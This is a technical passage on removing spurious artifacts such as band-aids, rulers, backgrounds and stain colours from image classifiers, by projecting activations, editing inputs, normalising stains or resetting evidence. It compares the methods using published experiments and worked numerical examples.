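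A network may rely on several artifacts, such as band-aids, skin markers and reflections. Bareeva and colleagues place their directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V and require the corrected activations to match the reference point along all of them. The same derivation, with one multiplier per artifact, gives

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z).

The reference point is now the average of samples that contain none of the artifacts. The entries of VᵀV are the dot products between the directions. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the formula subtracts each artifact's component separately. Otherwise, the inverse corrects for the directions' overlap and lengths, so here the columns need not be unit vectors.

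When the directions overlap, applying the single-artifact projection once for each direction is not equivalent to projecting them all out together. For example, v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Suppose z is zero and a sample has the activations (2, 1, 3), with the valid evidence in the third.

| Method | Result | Value along v₁ | Value along v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
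| v₁, then v₂ | (−0.48, 0.36, 3) | −0.48 | 0 |
| v₂, then v₁ | (0, −0.6, 3) | 0 | −0.48 |
| Both components subtracted together | (−1.2, −0.6, 3) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Joint formula | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 |

Projecting along v₁ sets the value along v₁ to zero, but projecting along v₂ then changes that value again because v₂ partly points the same way. The result depends on the order, and only the last artifact removed is at its clean value. Repeating the pair of projections would shrink the error, here from 0.48 to 0.17 after a second round, and would eventually reach the joint result. Subtracting both original components together removes their overlap twice.

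When two directions are almost identical, as they may be for artifacts that usually appear together, the joint formula removes both the direction they share and the direction of the small difference between them. That difference may be mostly estimation error, so the formula may erase an arbitrary direction that could hold valid features. If the two directions are exactly the same, VᵀV has no inverse, and one of them has to be dropped. Each additional independent direction removes one more dimension from the activations of every sample.

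### Why the choice of layer matters

v and z are specific to one layer, so moving the projection to another layer requires fitting them again. Choosing the layer means finding where a single direction best describes the artifact.

The choice of layer depends on the artifact. Suppose a patch raises the activation at whichever of a layer's 49 grid positions it occupies. If the patch always sits in the same corner, it shifts every image's activations in the same way, and one direction describes the shift perfectly. If the patch is equally likely to appear at any position, the average shift spreads evenly over all 49, and its cosine similarity with the shift of any single image is only 1/7, or 0.14. Projecting out this average would leave 99% of each image's shift in place. A later layer that responds to the patch in the same way wherever it appears would again have one common shift.

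Later layers discard detail, which suits them to objects that vary but can harm the representation of a fixed pattern, such as a border that always covers the same pixels. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* describes the penultimate layer as the common choice because later layers capture more abstract concepts, but treats the best layer as specific to each problem.

### The ImageNet experiments

Anders and colleagues compared layers in a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. They applied the projection to the input pixels (layer 0) or at layer 4 or 10 of the convolutional part. They evaluated each version on 100 randomly chosen classes, including the class with the artifact.

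Two artifacts were measured most closely. Many images of the class "laptop" show the same computer-rendered lid from the same angle on a white background, with different pictures printed on it. Many images of the class "stole", a kind of shawl, show the garment on a mannequin whose head appears in various places and poses.

A mannequin head has no fixed pattern of pixels to paste into other images, so the researchers added the artifact vector to the activations of every test sample. They recorded the logits of the sample's true class and of the class with the artifact. Before averaging, they divided each sample's logits by the largest absolute value among them, which puts all logits between −1 and 1. They preferred logits to probabilities because small changes are hard to see in probabilities spread over 1,000 classes.

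The average normalised logits for the mannequin head at layer 4 were as follows.

| Activations | True class | "Stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Artifact vector added | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Artifact vector added, then corrected | 0.87 | 0.11 |

Adding the vector made the network favour "stole" on average, whatever the image showed, and the correction almost restored the original values. The recovery is weak evidence, though, because the test adds the same vector that the correction removes. The result on unmodified activations is more informative, because the correction changed the average logits by at most 0.03 for both artifacts at all three layers, so it did little harm to the average clean sample.

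The increase for "stole" shows that the vector contains something typical of that class, but this could be the garment or the mannequin. Adding the vector failed to raise the artifact's class above the true class in two cases, the lid at layer 0 and the mannequin head at layer 10. Anders and colleagues link these exceptions to how readily each layer represents each artifact. The mannequin head result may mean that a vector for the head alone pushes the prediction less than one that also contains features of real stoles.

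To see what the vectors represented, the researchers made heatmaps at layers 4 and 10 for six artifacts, with three example images each. One type of heatmap showed which pixels raised the artifact's detector score, and another showed which pixels the network relied on less after the correction.

| Artifact | Class | Appearance | Better layer | Result at the other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid | Laptop | Fixed | 4 | The detector responded only to the lid's corners, and the correction also suppressed the printed picture |
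| Border | Mountain bike | Fixed | 4 | Similar loss of precision |
| Rounded image corners | Stole | Fixed | 4 | The correction suppressed the garment instead of the corners |
| Mannequin head | Stole | Variable | 10 | The detector also responded to the garment |
| Coloured pattern | Ocarina | Variable | 10 | Less successful suppression |
| Upper body | Swimming trunks | Variable | 10 | Diffuse heatmaps |

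The fixed artifacts did better at the earlier layer and the variable ones at the later layer, as the calculation with the patch suggests. The lid has the same outline in every image, so layer 4 could represent it as one pattern of edges, while layer 10 had lost most of that outline. Mannequin heads differ in their pixels and edges, but layer 10 responds to them more uniformly. For the swimming trunks, the correction at layer 10 even increased the network's reliance on the trunks themselves. These are judgements by eye from a few images, but all six fit this pattern.

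All the images with the rounded-corner artifact also show the same person in the same blue stole, so the two groups of samples differ in both the corners and the garment. At layer 4 the projection removed the corners, the simpler feature. At layer 10 it removed the stole, the more complex one, and the network's reliance on the corners rose. Changing the layer changes which of the two features the projection removes, but it cannot fix a direction that comes from badly matched samples.

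Two further experiments by Anders and colleagues support the link between complexity and depth. In the first, SpRAy's clusters separated most clearly at the input for "laptop" and "mountain bike" and at layer 4 for "swimming trunks". In the second, which retrained the head with A-ClArC, a fixed jigsaw pattern was easiest to unlearn at the input and the mannequin head at layer 10. But the exact layers do not carry over between methods. SpRAy separated the laptop lids best at the input, while the projection seemed to work best on them at layer 4.

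### Choosing a layer in practice

A late layer did best in the same comparison on skin images. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 on ISIC 2019, where coloured band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi (moles). They added the band-aid vector to the activations of all samples and recorded the average probabilities of the true class and of the nevus class.

| Layer | True class: before → vector added | Nevus: before → vector added |
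|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 → 0.38 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.97 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.97 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.94 |

A vector that represents band-aids should make the network more confident of a nevus. At layer 0, the pixel-level vector did the opposite, so the network did not treat it as a band-aid. This is unsurprising because band-aids vary in colour, shape and position. The correction at layer 0 still raised the true class back to 0.83, so measuring recovery alone would have missed the problem. At layer 4, the vector had the expected effect, but the heatmaps showed that it also responded to the moles. At layer 10, it responded almost only to the band-aids, and the corrected network relied more on the mole.

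The number of predictions that change is no better a guide. On Adience, a set of face photographs, Anders and colleagues corrected a gender classifier that treated shirt collars as a sign of a male face. The table shows how many of the classifier's errors each correction fixed and how many of its correct answers each made wrong.

| Layer | Errors fixed: male | Errors fixed: female | Correct answers spoiled: male | Correct answers spoiled: female |
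|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Correcting at layer 0 fixed the largest share of errors, although adding that layer's vector had made the network less confident that a face was male, when a collar should make it more confident. Anders and colleagues suggest that early changes have more effect because they pass through more of the network. The correction fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. But the classifier had been right about 94% of the time, so the correction spoiled more answers than it fixed, and overall accuracy fell.

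A sensible procedure is to fit v at several layers, discard those where adding v does not shift predictions toward the artifact's class, and inspect the heatmaps for the rest. If the artifact can be inserted into images, the cosine similarity between v and the true shift in activations is a firmer check. Delzer and Bender instead searched automatically over layers, direction types and pooling methods. They call the right layer crucial but warn that finding it may take extensive tuning, for which small medical datasets contain few suitable validation images. Bareeva and colleagues avoided the search by always projecting after the last convolutional layer. This is a reasonable default for objects whose position varies, such as band-aids, but less obviously suitable for a watermark in a fixed corner. The best layer may also differ between images.

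A network that relies on both kinds of artifact may need two projections at different layers. The joint formula cannot combine them, because it requires all directions to belong to the same layer. The earlier projection also changes the activations that reach the later one, so v and z for the later layer should be computed from activations recorded with the earlier projection applied.

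## Correcting the input instead of the activations

Input correction changes only the image, so it needs no access to the activations, and a hospital can use it on a classifier that it can only query. A person can also inspect the corrected image for leftover artifacts or accidental damage. But the correction has to handle the artifact's many possible appearances in raw pixels, before the network has reduced them to a common response.

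### Three ways to correct an image

The projection formula can be applied to both pixels and activations. Delzer and Bender describe applying it before the first layer. The reference point z is then the average clean image, and v has one component for each pixel value.

Suppose that an opaque watermark always gives the same pixels the values w, and that clean images have the average values m there. If the two groups of images otherwise match, the pattern direction is v = (w − m)/‖w − m‖. Projecting the watermarked pixels gives

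w − v vᵀ(w − m) = m.

The projection replaces the watermark with the average of the clean images. It also alters any clean images that happen to resemble the watermark in this area, removing the resemblance.

A second approach changes only the pixels where the artifact is. Masking fills them with a constant colour, cropping cuts them off, and inpainting replaces them with generated content. All three require knowing where the artifact is in each image, which is easy if its location is fixed. In HAM10000, a public set of about 10,000 dermoscopic images, Attia and Mukherjee found that a ruler often appears in the upper right corner, so they could exclude that zone from every image. Hair is harder to locate because it is thin, overlaps itself and can resemble the skin or lesion behind it. Wegley and colleagues outlined hair and rulers with ChimeraNet, a network that marks their pixels, and corrected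 the outlines by hand.

Heatmaps are a risky substitute for such outlines. Attia and Mukherjee wanted to outline the lesions with Grad-CAM++, a heatmap method, but it also consistently highlighted the ruler's sharp edges. Without the excluded zone, their lesion masks would have included the ruler.

Removing one artifact can also leave others in place. Attia and Mukherjee cite an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin-lesion classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion itself was removed from the images. The classifiers apparently relied on rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame, so masking only the ruler would leave the other three.

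The third approach changes the whole image, so it doesn't require locating the artifact. Normalisation gives every image the same colour characteristics, such as those of one laboratory's tissue samples. Regeneration passes the image through a generative model to produce a similar image that should no longer contain the artifact.

Researchers also use many of these edits to prepare training data. *DDB* (2025) creates extra training images with diffusion-based inpainting, and Attia and Mukherjee use their lesion masks in the same way. The network then learns new weights and receives ordinary images at prediction time. Input correction keeps the weights fixed and gives the network edited images, which may contain grey rectangles or synthetic skin that were absent from its training data. Good results from retraining on edited images therefore don't show that editing the input would work without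 retraining.

### Where projecting pixels and projecting activations differ

Logistic regression calculates its score wᵀx + b directly from the input. The input and the activations are therefore the same vector, and projecting either one is the same operation. Anders and colleagues fold this projection into new weights.

The two projections can also coincide when the classifier has a linear extractor, a(x) = Wx. If the artifact shifts the input along the unit vector u, it shifts the activations along Wu. Projecting out either direction gives an image the same activations with and without the artifact. If W also preserves lengths and angles, so that WᵀW is the identity matrix, then v = Wu is a unit vector and

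v vᵀ(Wx − Wz) = Wu uᵀWᵀW(x − z) = W u uᵀ(x − z).

The left side is what the activation projection subtracts, and the right side is the pixel projection's change after it passes through W. The two corrections therefore agree for every image. If W distorts angles, both still remove the artifact, but they can affect clean images differently.

A real network alternates linear steps with nonlinear ones, such as rectifiers and maxima. The nonlinear steps can destroy information that was present in the pixels, which favours correcting the input. They can also give different pixel patterns the same response, which favours correcting the activations. Two small networks illustrate these effects.

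The first network has two inputs and two hidden units,

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂),

where ReLU is a rectifier. The valid signal is x₁ = 1 and the artifact is x₂ = 2. The pixel projection sets x₂ to its clean value of 0. The activation projection sets a₂ to 0, since only the artifact activates that unit.

| Image | Input | Activations | After activation projection | After pixel projection |
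|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, clean | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| No signal, clean | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Signal with artifact | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| No signal with artifact | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The artifact makes x₁ − x₂ negative, so the rectifier erases the signal. Both images with the artifact then have the activations (0, 2). No function of the activations can tell them apart, so no correction at this layer can recover the signal. The pixels still contain the signal, so removing the artifact from them restores it in the activations. This works only if the artifact leaves the signal in the pixels, as a colour cast or a translucent mark may do. If an opaque patch covers a lesion, neither kind of correction can recover the evidence.

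In the second network, a bright spot appears at either of two pixels, and the only activation is the larger of the two values, a = max(x₁, x₂). The clean image is (0, 0), and the artifact images are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average shift is (0.5, 0.5), so the pixel direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting (1, 0) subtracts (0.5, 0.5), which leaves

(0.5, −0.5).

The maximum is now 0.5, so half of the response to the spot remains. The projection has also given a pixel that had no spot a negative brightness, which no photograph could contain.

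After taking the maximum, both artifact images have an activation of 1. Setting it to its clean value of 0 completely removes the response to the spot, wherever it was, but also removes the response to any valid bright object, because the maximum doesn't show what caused it. If the location of the spot is known, masking is better than either projection, since it turns (1, 0) into (0, 0) and leaves the other pixel unchanged.

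### Projecting colour out of handwritten digits

Anders and colleagues compared projection on pixels with projection on activations in their Colored MNIST experiment. They applied the projection either at the input or after the first convolutional layer of the ten networks, each trained with some examples of a different digit coloured. They then tinted none, half or all of the test images, including those of the other digits, and averaged the accuracy over the ten digits.

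On the tinted test sets, the corrected network was more accurate than the original at both layers. Its accuracy still fell somewhat as the share of tinted images grew, so the projection did not remove all of the colour's influence. The results also varied widely between digits. Anders and colleagues suggest that a direction fitted to examples of one digit may not transfer well to the others.

This is plausible because turning a white zero blue removes red and green from the pixels that form the zero and leaves the black background unchanged. The average shift is therefore a loss of red and green in the shape of a zero, which matches the shift for a blue digit one only where the two shapes overlap. A nonlinear input correction could avoid this mismatch. If the tint leaves at least one colour channel at full strength, replacing each pixel's three values with the largest of them restores the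 white digit exactly, whatever its shape.

As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with random directions. The projection then reduced accuracy considerably in every case, even without tinted images. They conclude that the fitted directions meaningfully represent the colour.

The size of this loss is puzzling, though. A colour image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2,352 values, so projecting out a random unit vector removes on average only 1/2,352 of the image's squared distance from the reference point, which should hardly affect the prediction. One possible explanation is that the random vectors were longer than 1. For example, a vector of 2,352 random numbers with variance 1 has a length of about 48, so the formula would subtract about 2,352 times too much. In that case, the control would measure the effect of bad scaling and provide little evidence about the fitted direction.

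A second test added the fitted vector to the images or activations instead of tinting the digits. The correction again helped, but this is weak evidence for the same reason as in the ImageNet experiments. Heatmaps of the detector score gave more independent evidence. For the blue tint, the detector relied mainly on the red and green channels, which change when a white digit turns blue. It picked out these channels more precisely at the input than after the first convolutional layer, because colour is a simple property of pixels and the layer's processing did not help to detect it.

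### Removing a background before or inside the network

The best direct comparison of correcting the input with correcting inside the network involves artifacts whose location is known. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used two sets of composite images, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Waterbirds shows land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. UrbanCars shows urban and country cars with two artifacts, the background and an additional object, each of which matches the car in 95% of the training images. They fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and then froze their weights.

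They first asked how long the artifact's influence stays where the artifact entered the network. For each image they made a reference image with the same bird or car but without the original artifact. On Waterbirds, for example, they replaced a water background with a land background. They then carried out what they call a withdrawal experiment:

1. Process the original and the reference image, and record the activations at 17 points in ResNet-50 or 13 in ViT-B/16.
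2. At one of these points, take the activations of the original image and replace those at the artifact's positions with the activations from the reference image.
3. Let the rest of the network process the result, and record the logit of the class that the network originally predicted.
4. Repeat this separately for every point.

If z(original), z(reference) and z(replaced) are the three logits, the withdrawability is

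W = (z(original) − z(replaced)) / (z(original) − z(reference)).

For example, if the original logit is 5, the reference logit is 1 and the replacement lowers the logit to 2, then W = 3/4, meaning that replacing the activations at the artifact's positions removed three quarters of the artifact's effect. The researchers included only images for which editing the artifact lowered the logit by at least 0.5, so the denominator is never close to zero.

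W was high in early layers and fell in later ones. Wang and Lu defined lock-in as the first point at which W is at most 0.2 and stays there for at least three consecutive points. They reported its depth on a scale from 0 (the first recording point) to 1 (the last). They also measured what share of the difference between the two images' activations remained at the artifact's positions.

| Data and network | Images with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Difference spread before lock-in |
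|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 82.9% |

A depth of 0.61 in ResNet-50 is about the eleventh of the 17 points. By then, other positions contain enough information about the background to sustain its effect on the prediction. The last column gives the share of images in which the difference spread beyond the artifact's positions before lock-in, counting only images where both changes occurred.

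Several controls suggest that this pattern is specific to the artifact. Neither replacing activations at random positions nor swapping one water background for another reproduced it. Replacing a larger area around the artifact delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. The exact depth of lock-in depends on the reference image. Drawing the new background at random instead of choosing the opposite type changed the depth by a median of 0.11 across 2,312 images.

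Lock-in describes a correction that acts only at the artifact's original positions. Replacing all the activations at any layer with those of the reference image would reproduce the reference prediction exactly. A projection can also change activations at every position, so a late projection need not fail. The experiment does show that masking part of a late layer is a poor way to remove an artifact.

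Wang and Lu then built a correction called Evidence Reset, which acts before lock-in. It deletes the activations at the artifact's positions and reconstructs them from the surrounding ones. A second small network, the selector, takes the image and a mask of the artifact as input and outputs either the layer to reset or no reset. The table compares this correction with a version that always uses the best single layer, and with removing the artifact from the input. Aligned accuracy is the accuracy on images whose artifacts match the class. All figures are averages over both networks.

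| Correction | Waterbirds: worst-group | Waterbirds: aligned | UrbanCars: worst-group | UrbanCars: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| Input removal | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.9% | 73.9% | 96.1% |
| Reset at a layer chosen for each image | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

Input removal raised worst-group accuracy by 10 percentage points on Waterbirds and 16 on UrbanCars, but lowered aligned accuracy by 5 and 8 points, respectively. The resets did better on both measures, though their advantage depended on the layer. At a depth of 0.92, a fixed reset had lower worst-group accuracy than input removal for both networks and both sets of images.

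These results do not show that a linear projection would beat input removal. The reset is a trained module with about 4.4 million parameters for ResNet-50 and 2.0 million for ViT-B/16, plus about 0.46 million for the selector. The researchers trained it on pairs of original and edited images with their class labels. It leaves the classifier's weights fixed but needs a mask for every image. Projection correction uses neither a mask nor a comparable trained module.

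The input edit may also have been unusually harmful. Wang and Lu's editing method replaces a background with one of the opposite type, so a waterbird on water becomes a waterbird on land. For a network that associates land with land birds, this reverses the artifact's influence instead of removing it. If the test used the same replacement, as their description indicates, it turned aligned images into misleading ones and vice versa. That alone would lower aligned accuracy and raise worst-group accuracy, though Wang and Lu attribute the loss of aligned accuracy to removing context before the network could use it. A neutral background might have done less damage.

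The researchers also report how far each corrected prediction remained from the prediction for the reference image. If D measures the distance between two sets of class probabilities, this residual is

D(corrected, reference) / D(original, reference),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Input removal had a residual of 0.36 on Waterbirds and 0.41 on UrbanCars, against 0.14 and 0.17 for the layer-selecting reset.

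By this definition, input removal should have a residual of exactly 0 if the corrected image is the reference image. Missing context cannot explain a nonzero residual, because the reference image lacks the same context. On Waterbirds, a possible explanation is that the two images had different replacement backgrounds. But on UrbanCars, the researchers removed the additional object by restoring the original pixels behind it, so only one corrected image is possible. The residual for these objects was still 0.46 in ResNet-50 and 0.42 in ViT-B/16. The appendix's definitions do not account for these values, so the values are poor evidence that an artifact continues to influence the network after it is removed from the input.

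#### When the mask is wrong

Any correction at a known location depends on the mask. Wang and Lu tested their reset on Waterbirds with deliberately damaged masks. With the correct masks, worst-group accuracy in this test was 85.4%, well below the 93.8% in the main comparison, so only the differences within the test are informative. Enlarging the masks by 40% lowered accuracy to 80.9%, while shrinking them by 40% lowered it to 76.4%. Cutting holes of the same total area into them lowered it most, to 70.7%, because the background remained visible in several places.

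A mask that is slightly too large therefore seems safer than one that misses part of the artifact. This applies more to a background than to a ruler beside a small lesion, where an oversized mask could cover the lesion's edge.

Correcting only one of two artifacts leaves the other active. When the reset removed only the background from UrbanCars images, worst-group accuracy reached 68.1%, and the network's reliance on the second artifact, an additional object, rose slightly. Correcting the background first and the object at the same or a later layer raised worst-group accuracy to 80.1%.

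### Normalising the colours of tissue images

Masks don't help with an artifact that affects every pixel, such as the colour of a tissue sample. Pathologists dye tissue to make its structures visible, and the colours vary with the laboratory and the scanner. If one hospital contributes more cancer samples than another, a network can learn to associate the first hospital's colours with cancer.

Stain normalisation converts all images to the same colours. The common method of Macenko and colleagues works in four steps:

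1. Convert each pixel's intensity I to an optical density, −log(I/I₀), where I₀ is the intensity without any tissue. Dyes combine additively on this scale.
2. Estimate the colours of the two dyes from the main directions in which the pixels' densities vary. These colours form the columns of a matrix S.
3. Calculate the amount of each dye in each pixel, C, so that the densities are approximately SC.
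4. Replace S with the dye colours of a reference image, and convert the result back to intensities.

The amounts in C should reflect the tissue, and the colours in S should reflect the laboratory, so the method tries to change S and keep C. It assumes that the same two dyes explain the colours of both images.

*How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) tested fixed models on 18,000 images with Macenko normalisation and 18,000 without it, all from the same slides. Every model performed worse without normalisation, with drops ranging from 2% for BiomedCLIP to 12% for a version of MI-Zero. The likely reason is that the models had mostly learned from normalised images, and normalisation made the test images resemble them. The improvement therefore doesn't show that normalisation removed a shortcut.

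*When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) reports a similar gap for foundation models, large networks whose activations many classifiers use as input. Mean balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, was 94.0% on a normalised set of colon tissue images and 86.9% on the unnormalised version. Averaging predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of each image, another correction that leaves the weights fixed, gained only 0.3 percentage points.

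Images from other hospitals are a harder test. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) used three foundation models to classify tissue images from three outside sources. The table gives accuracy with and without stain normalisation.

| Source | UNI | Prov-GigaPath | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% → 89.2% | 71.6% → 73.0% | 78.1% → 87.9% |
| 2 | 81.6% → 82.6% | 69.0% → 69.1% | 80.1% → 82.0% |
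| 3 | 72.2% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 63.9% | 52.6% → 57.2% |

Accuracy rose in seven of the nine cases, but several gains were tiny, and UNI lost 13 points on the third source. The same source produced the largest gain for Prov-GigaPath. Since the images were the same, the effect depends on how each model uses colour, so a hospital would have to test normalisation on its own classifier.

One reason for the mixed results is that normalisation also affects valid information. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) measured how strongly several models' activations reflected the individual slide and the disease. Macenko normalisation reduced the slide's influence by 5.5% (CONCH) to 20.5% (PLIP). It also reduced the disease's influence, though by less. Most of the slide's influence remained, so colour was only part of what distinguished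 the slides.

*HistoFID* (2026) similarly reports that normalisation barely reduced the distance between the activations of two image collections, one public and one from the researchers' own institution, and sometimes increased it. The collections differed in tissue and dyes as well as colour. In each of the six networks in this study, shifting the hue had at most 11% of the effect of the most disruptive edit, while strong JPEG compression had between 24% and 100%. An edit that preserves an image's colours can therefore still change the activations considerably.

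A newer approach trains the normaliser to avoid such side effects. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation shifts the activations even of models that are robust to stain differences, which suggests that normalisation alters more than colour. Its method penalises changes to the shapes in the tissue and to a foundation model's activations. It achieved the highest accuracy on images from other hospitals among the normalisers compared. But training the normaliser requires a foundation model, and the method may preserve an artifact that this model represents as part of the tissue's content.

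### Regenerating images to remove a backdoor trigger

A backdoor trigger can be invisible, so a person may not know where it is or what it looks like. Purification is meant to remove the trigger without this knowledge. It usually uses a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. Adding noise to an image obscures the trigger, and the model then removes the noise and fills in plausible details. More noise removes more of the trigger but also more of the original image.

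*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested one such method, DataElixir, against a trigger designed to be imperceptible. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

| Images | Without purification | With purification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S (everyday objects) | 98.3% | 78.3% |
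| ImageNet-10-S (everyday objects) | 72.4% | 51.2% |
| CelebA-S (faces) | 97.6% | 81.5% |

Purification lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the trigger still worked on more than half of the images. This is indirect evidence for input correction, because DataElixir is designed to clean a poisoned dataset before training. The attack is also a difficult case, and a conspicuous grey square might be easier to remove. Even a large fall in attack success would not justify recommending purification, because regenerating clean images could remove fine details needed for diagnosis.

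### Comparing the approaches

The choice between correcting the input and correcting the activations depends mainly on whether the artifact's location is known, whether the artifact covers or suppresses valid evidence, and whether the operator can access the network's internal layers.

| Approach | Needs | Preserves | Destroys or adds | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel projection | A fixed pixel pattern; no location for each image and no access to internals | Everything perpendicular to the pattern | Valid content that resembles the pattern, even in clean images; can create impossible pixel values | The corrected image shows the change |
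| Masking, cropping or inpainting | The artifact's location in each image; no access to internals | All pixels outside the edited or cropped area | Valid content that overlaps with the artifact; can add unnatural edges or invented tissue | The corrected image shows the change |
| Normalising or regenerating the image | Reference colours or a generative model; no location and no access to internals | Ideally, the shapes and structures in the image | Valid colour or fine detail; the image may look natural even where its content has changed | Possible, but small changes across the whole image are hard to notice |
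| Activation projection | Examples with and without the artifact, and access to a layer; no location | Activations perpendicular to the artifact direction | Valid features that overlap with the direction; cannot restore evidence lost in earlier layers; can create activations that no real image produces | Only indirect, for example through heatmaps |
| Evidence Reset | The artifact's location, access to internals, and edited image pairs for training | Activations outside the artifact's positions at the chosen layer | Valid features at those positions, which it replaces with a reconstruction | Only indirect; the mask shows where the reset acts |

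## What the projection does to clean samples

P-ClArC assumes that all clean samples have the same value along v. In practice these values often vary, and the projection can then turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

### How far a clean logit moves

For a linear head with the logit w·a + b, where the dot stands for the dot product, replacing a with a − v vᵀ(a − z) changes the logit by

−(w·v)(v·(a − z)).

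The factor w·v is how much the logit rises per unit of movement along v, and v·(a − z) is the sample's distance from the clean average along v. The projection is harmless if either factor is zero, but if w·v is zero, the head does not use the direction, so the correction is also useless. If neither is zero, the logit moves. The prediction changes only if the logit crosses zero, so samples near the decision boundary are most at risk.

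The benefit of the projection also depends on w·v. An artifact that shifts activations by s along v adds s(w·v) to the logit, and the projection removes this amount. If clean samples have a standard deviation of σ along v, the projection typically changes their logits by σ|w·v|. The ratio of harm to benefit is therefore σ/s. This ratio does not depend on the head, so researchers can estimate it from the activations alone.

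Averaging over clean samples hides this harm, because the distances v·(a − z) cancel out and the average logit of a linear head stays the same. Anders and colleagues found only small changes in average logits on ImageNet, but the logits of individual images may have changed more. If z comes from only one class, the distances cancel only within that class, and the clean samples of another class can all shift in the same direction.

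With more than two classes, the formula applies to the difference between two classes' scores, and w is the difference between their weights. For a nonlinear head, the gradient of the logit replaces w, and the formula is accurate only for small movements.

### A worked example with a tilted direction

In the earlier example, the head had weights (1, 2) and bias −2. The first activation was valid evidence for class A, and the second rose with the artifact. When the projection used the correct direction, (0, 1), the clean class-A sample at (2.5, 0.2) kept its logit of 0.9.

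Suppose the estimated direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which is 37 degrees off, and the clean average is z = (1, 0.2). The clean sample differs from z by (1.5, 0), which is 0.9 along v. Since w·v = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, removing this difference along v lowers the logit by 2.2 × 0.9 = 1.98, to −1.08, and the head now predicts class B.

| Sample | Activations | Logit before | Distance along v | Logit after |
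|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, clean | (2.5, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.08 |
| Class B, clean | (0.5, 0.2) | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.44 |
| Class A with artifact | (2.5, 1.2) | 2.9 | 1.7 | −0.84 |
| Class B with artifact | (0.5, 1.2) | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.20 |

The head now assigns all four samples to class B, and the clean class-A sample has the lowest logit. Folding the projection into the weights changes them from (1, 2) to (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24). The valid feature's weight is now negative, so more evidence for class A lowers the logit. A test of the artifact's influence alone would suggest that the correction had worked, because the artifact's weight has fallen by 88%.

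An error of 37 degrees is not unusual, since even the best ResNet18 direction in the alignment measurements had an average cosine of only 0.82 with the true shifts. But the example is a bad case because the whole error lies along the only valid feature. In a layer with hundreds of activations, much of the error may lie in directions that the head hardly uses.

### Two reasons why clean samples vary along v

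One reason is entanglement, meaning that the artifact direction overlaps with directions that carry valid features. Badly matched samples can cause this overlap. The network can also cause it by representing the artifact in much the same way as a valid feature, in which case even a perfect estimate of the artifact's shift overlaps with that feature.

The other reason is that a feature can be an artifact for one class and valid for another. In an example from Bareeva and colleagues, horse pictures often show striped hurdles, so a network learns to treat stripes as evidence for a horse. Stripes are an artifact there, but they also distinguish zebras from horses. A projection that removes the stripe direction from every image removes this evidence from zebra images too.

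A better estimate of v can reduce entanglement that comes from the samples, but it cannot protect the zebras, because the projection is removing the feature it is meant to remove. To protect them, the correction must depend on the class.

### Measuring the overlap

Bareeva and colleagues tested whether clean samples share one value along v by calculating vᵀa for 500 randomly chosen clean samples and for all samples with the artifact. They did this in two ResNet18 networks, one trained on the synthetic birds with the green-box backdoor and the other on ISIC 2019. The clean samples' values varied considerably in both networks.

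Clean bird samples from class 1, the backdoor's target class, had high values along the green-box direction. Suppressing that direction pushed them towards class 0, often across the decision boundary, and accuracy on clean samples fell below 50%.

This overlap may arise because the box has to move activations towards class 1 for the head to predict that class. Poor matching is a less likely explanation, because the researchers fitted the direction to matched pairs of class-0 birds. The choice of z may have added to the damage. If z was the average of the same class-0 birds, as the paper's definition implies, the projection gave every class-1 bird the value typical of class 0.

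In the skin images, the "reflection" direction represents the bright spots that a lamp leaves on a photograph. Clean images with pale skin or white patches also had high values along this direction, so projecting it out may also remove information that matters for a diagnosis.

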